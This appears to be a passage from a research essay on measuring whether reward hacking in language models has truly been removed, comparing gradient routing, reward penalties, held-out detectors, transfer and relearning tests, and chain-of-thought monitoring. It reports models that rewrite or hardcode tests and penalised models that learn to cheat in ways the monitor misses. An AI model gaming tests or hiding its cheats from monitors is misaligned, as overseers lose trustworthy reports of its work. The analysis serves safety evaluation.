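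Suppose a task pays 1 for passing a test and 0 otherwise. A model solves a share h of the problems honestly, cheats in flagged ways on a share d, and cheats in unflagged ways on a share u. If every cheat passes, the proxy reward is h + d + u. A cautious developer might subtract twice the flagged rate before comparing models:

visible score = (h + d + u) − 2d = h + u − d

An unflagged cheat adds as much to this score as an honest solution, and subtracting a larger multiple of d would not change that. A model that solves 60% of problems honestly and cheats undetected on another 28% scores 0.88, while a model that solves 75% honestly and never cheats scores 0.75.

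Ward and colleagues applied this rule, proxy reward minus twice the flagged rate, to their Countdown-Code models. Among the models trained without routing, the rule selected one trained with a reward penalty, which actually gamed on 28% of attempts. The monitor could flag only replaced tests, and the penalty had taught the model to stop replacing them. A rule based on visible numbers can therefore select a bad model, but this result doesn't show that it would select one over a routed model.

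Developers also choose settings using visible numbers. Ward and colleagues did this deliberately when they tuned the learning rates for GRAFT, the reward penalty and preventative steering. Their penalty results therefore come from settings a real developer might choose, which may not be the ones with the least gaming.

Training several models and keeping the one that scores highest is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and each extra run makes it more likely that the model kept is gaming the score undetected. If one run in ten discovers an unflagged cheat that lifts its score above all the honest runs, a developer who trains 20 models and keeps the best has an 88% chance of keeping a cheating one.

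The monitor that routed a model's training is a particularly poor test of whether the gaming is gone. The kept parameters learned nothing directly from flagged attempts, so any gaming they picked up is probably of a kind that the monitor misses. The same is true of a model trained on data that the monitor filtered.

### Environments with a known answer

In Countdown-Code, a separate test that the model cannot edit reveals every successful cheat, including kinds that nobody listed in advance. Ward and colleagues' starting model cheated in ways other than the three main kinds in 0.4% of attempts.

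A developer who could reliably test for gaming on the real task could use that test as the reward. So ground truth is mostly available in substitute tasks, where a model may behave differently, especially if it recognises them as tests.

Ground truth about results can also miss a disposition to cheat, because a model that tries to rewrite a test and fails looks the same in the results as one that failed honestly. Wu and Tang's models often tried and failed to rewrite tests early in training. A developer who wants to measure this disposition should also count failed attempts to cheat.

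An environment where cheating is impossible can test a model's skill but not its honesty. For example, a model that would cheat at every opportunity could still do well on the versions of Ward and colleagues' puzzles that have no editable files.

### A detector kept out of training

For tasks without ground truth, a developer can keep a detector out of training and use it only for evaluation. Ward and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge the models they had trained on coding transcripts. It scored each attempt from 0 to 1 for gaming, and they counted scores of 0.8 or more as gaming. The judge's instructions were to consider the trained model's intent, which is closer to measuring a disposition than checking only the result.

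The researchers calibrated the judge on 19 known cheats and 150 labelled attempts. Even if it caught all 19, its recall on similar cheats could be as low as about 85%, at 95% confidence. The labelled attempts may narrow that range, but neither set shows how well the judge would detect a new kind of cheat.

The most important measure is how often the reserved detector catches cheats that the training monitor misses. Suppose each catches 80% of cheats. If their misses are independent, the reserved detector still catches 80% of the cheats the monitor misses. But if both miss 15 of every 100 cheats, it catches only 5 of the monitor's 20 misses, or 25%. A remedy that removes only the gaming the monitor flags would leave those 20 cheats, and with this overlap the detector would be far less reliable at finding them than its overall recall suggests.

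The overlap between two detectors can also be used to estimate roughly how many cases both missed. METR's two detection methods found four and three cases of gaming, with two in common. If their misses were independent, the total would be about 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. If the methods tended to miss the same cases, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments did, the true number would be higher.

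### Gaming on new tasks

Transfer tests show whether a model games on tasks outside its training. Ward and colleagues tested all their Countdown-Code models on LeetCode problems and on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. The table shows how often each model gamed. For methods other than GRAFT, each figure is the sum of the rates the researchers report for each kind of cheat.

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
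|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No remedy | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 24.8% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 42.6% |
| Two adapters, one deleted, no routing | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| GRAFT before deletion | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Anchor problems only | 0.7% | 8.8% |

This test would have revealed the problem with penalised models, which gamed on LeetCode about as often as GRAFT's models did before deletion. But the developer would have needed a better detector than the original monitor, which could flag only tests that always pass. On LeetCode, the penalised models used such tests in only 0.4% of attempts. They mostly wrote the visible test's expected answers into their programs.

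Deleting GRAFT's removable adapter returned the gaming rate to about that of the starting model on both sets. The deletion therefore seems to have removed the gaming that training added, but not the gaming that the starting model already did. The researchers evaluated the starting model only once, so the drop from 11.5% to 9.9% may be due to chance.

The LeetCode comparison also gives GRAFT an advantage, because anchor updates trained its kept adapter on LeetCode problems. Models trained only on those problems gamed even less. HumanEval is the fairer test, but the models gamed less on it to begin with, and GRAFT's gaming rate before deletion varied widely between runs.

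Ward and colleagues tried five less similar prompt formats, and only one exposed the gaming. In that format, the model could see the tests but not edit them. It gamed on 40.6% of LeetCode problems before deletion, compared with 12.3% for the starting model.

The other four formats did not detect gaming in a model that had certainly learned it, so a clean result can be misleading. If a developer had used only those formats after deletion, finding little gaming would have been weak evidence that it was gone. Routing has a practical advantage here because it provides a model known to game, the one with both adapters on. A developer can run each test on that model first and disregard any test that doesn't detect the gaming. With a penalty or a filter, the developer would have to train such a model separately.

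Deleting the removable adapter lowered task performance by three to seven points in the same four formats, so some useful skill had ended up in it. A developer who checked only for gaming would have missed this.

### Training the model again

Another test is to train the finished model on some of the unwanted material and measure how quickly the behaviour or knowledge returns. A fast return suggests that the remedy suppressed it without removing it.

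Cloud and colleagues retrained their small story models on 64 stories about trees, and recorded the lowest loss that each model reached on other tree stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best, while retraining undid most of the effect of the unlearning method RMU. Routing appeared to do better than RMU, but once the researchers corrected for the general damage that routing had done to the model, it only matched RMU. Combining routing with RMU worked better than either alone. When some labels were missing, routing resisted retraining better than filtering did.

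In a longer test, Shilov and colleagues trained all the parameters of their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text until each model predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Narrow filter | 85 million tokens |
| Broad filter | 92 million tokens |
| Routing | 92 million tokens |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the routed model needed about two-thirds as much to catch up. This is strong evidence that the model had lost most of its knowledge of biology. It is weaker evidence that routing removes more than filtering, because the routed model was also worse at general text and may have needed extra training for that reason. Shilov and colleagues checked this by retraining a narrow-filter model that had been trained less and was equally good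 at general text. The two models' results converged later in retraining.

Shilov and colleagues also looked at the loss on individual tokens, since a few extremely improbable words could raise the average. The routed model's predictions were worse across much of the biology text, which supports the same conclusion. However, loss measures how well a model predicts text, and they caution that it may not show what the model can do with its knowledge.

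Relearning tests are harder to interpret when applied to gaming. A model that has stopped rewriting tests still has the ability to do it, so a little training could bring the behaviour back even if the remedy had completely removed the tendency.

How quickly gaming returns in reinforcement learning also depends heavily on how often the model still games at the outset. GRAFT's deployed models cheated in 1.6% of Countdown-Code attempts and the starting model in 4.7%. In the two-action policy from the previous section, cheating takes about 70 steps to grow from 1.6% to 50%, but only 26 steps from 4.7%. The policy that starts at 1.6% would seem almost three times as resistant, although the two differ only in their starting rate.

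A fair test would therefore need a comparison model that had never been rewarded for gaming but gamed about as often at the start. The developer would train both models on the same faulty reward. If the treated model returned to gaming sooner, its earlier training had probably left an inclination that ordinary tests did not reveal. Ward and colleagues do not report a relearning test for GRAFT.

Instructions can also bring back a behaviour without any training. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to leave models able to use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt. A model that can program can likewise follow a description of an exploit. The useful test for gaming is whether the model cheats when invited to. GRAFT's coding model passed such a test on all 99 tasks, but the test covered only one way of asking.

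### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is especially valuable as a reserved detector because the model may write there that it intends to cheat, which is more direct evidence of a disposition than a suspicious program. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. It also warns that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative. Earlier experiments showed that penalising the reasoning can teach a model to leave its intentions out.

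In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that try to preserve this source of evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. It also recommends cleaning the training data and having graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Developers would then penalise what the model does while keeping its reasoning available for separate checks.

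The guidelines also call for live monitoring with high recall, and for tracking whether models recognise that someone is testing them, with thresholds for blocking. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

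Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning can be difficult in practice. OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to the reasoning in some training of its recent models, and offered evidence that the reasoning had remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

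Developers can check for this kind of damage directly. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI has also released some of its test data and code so that other developers can report comparable results. These tests can show that a model's reasoning is usually informative, but developers still cannot be sure that it will be informative about a cheat nobody has seen.

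If a developer used a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to guide gradient routing, it is unclear whether they could still trust the monitor afterwards. Routing would not reward the model for hiding its intentions, but the kept parameters would learn from cheats with innocent-looking reasoning and not from cheats the model openly planned, which might have a similar effect. Ward and colleagues did not test such a monitor in reinforcement learning.
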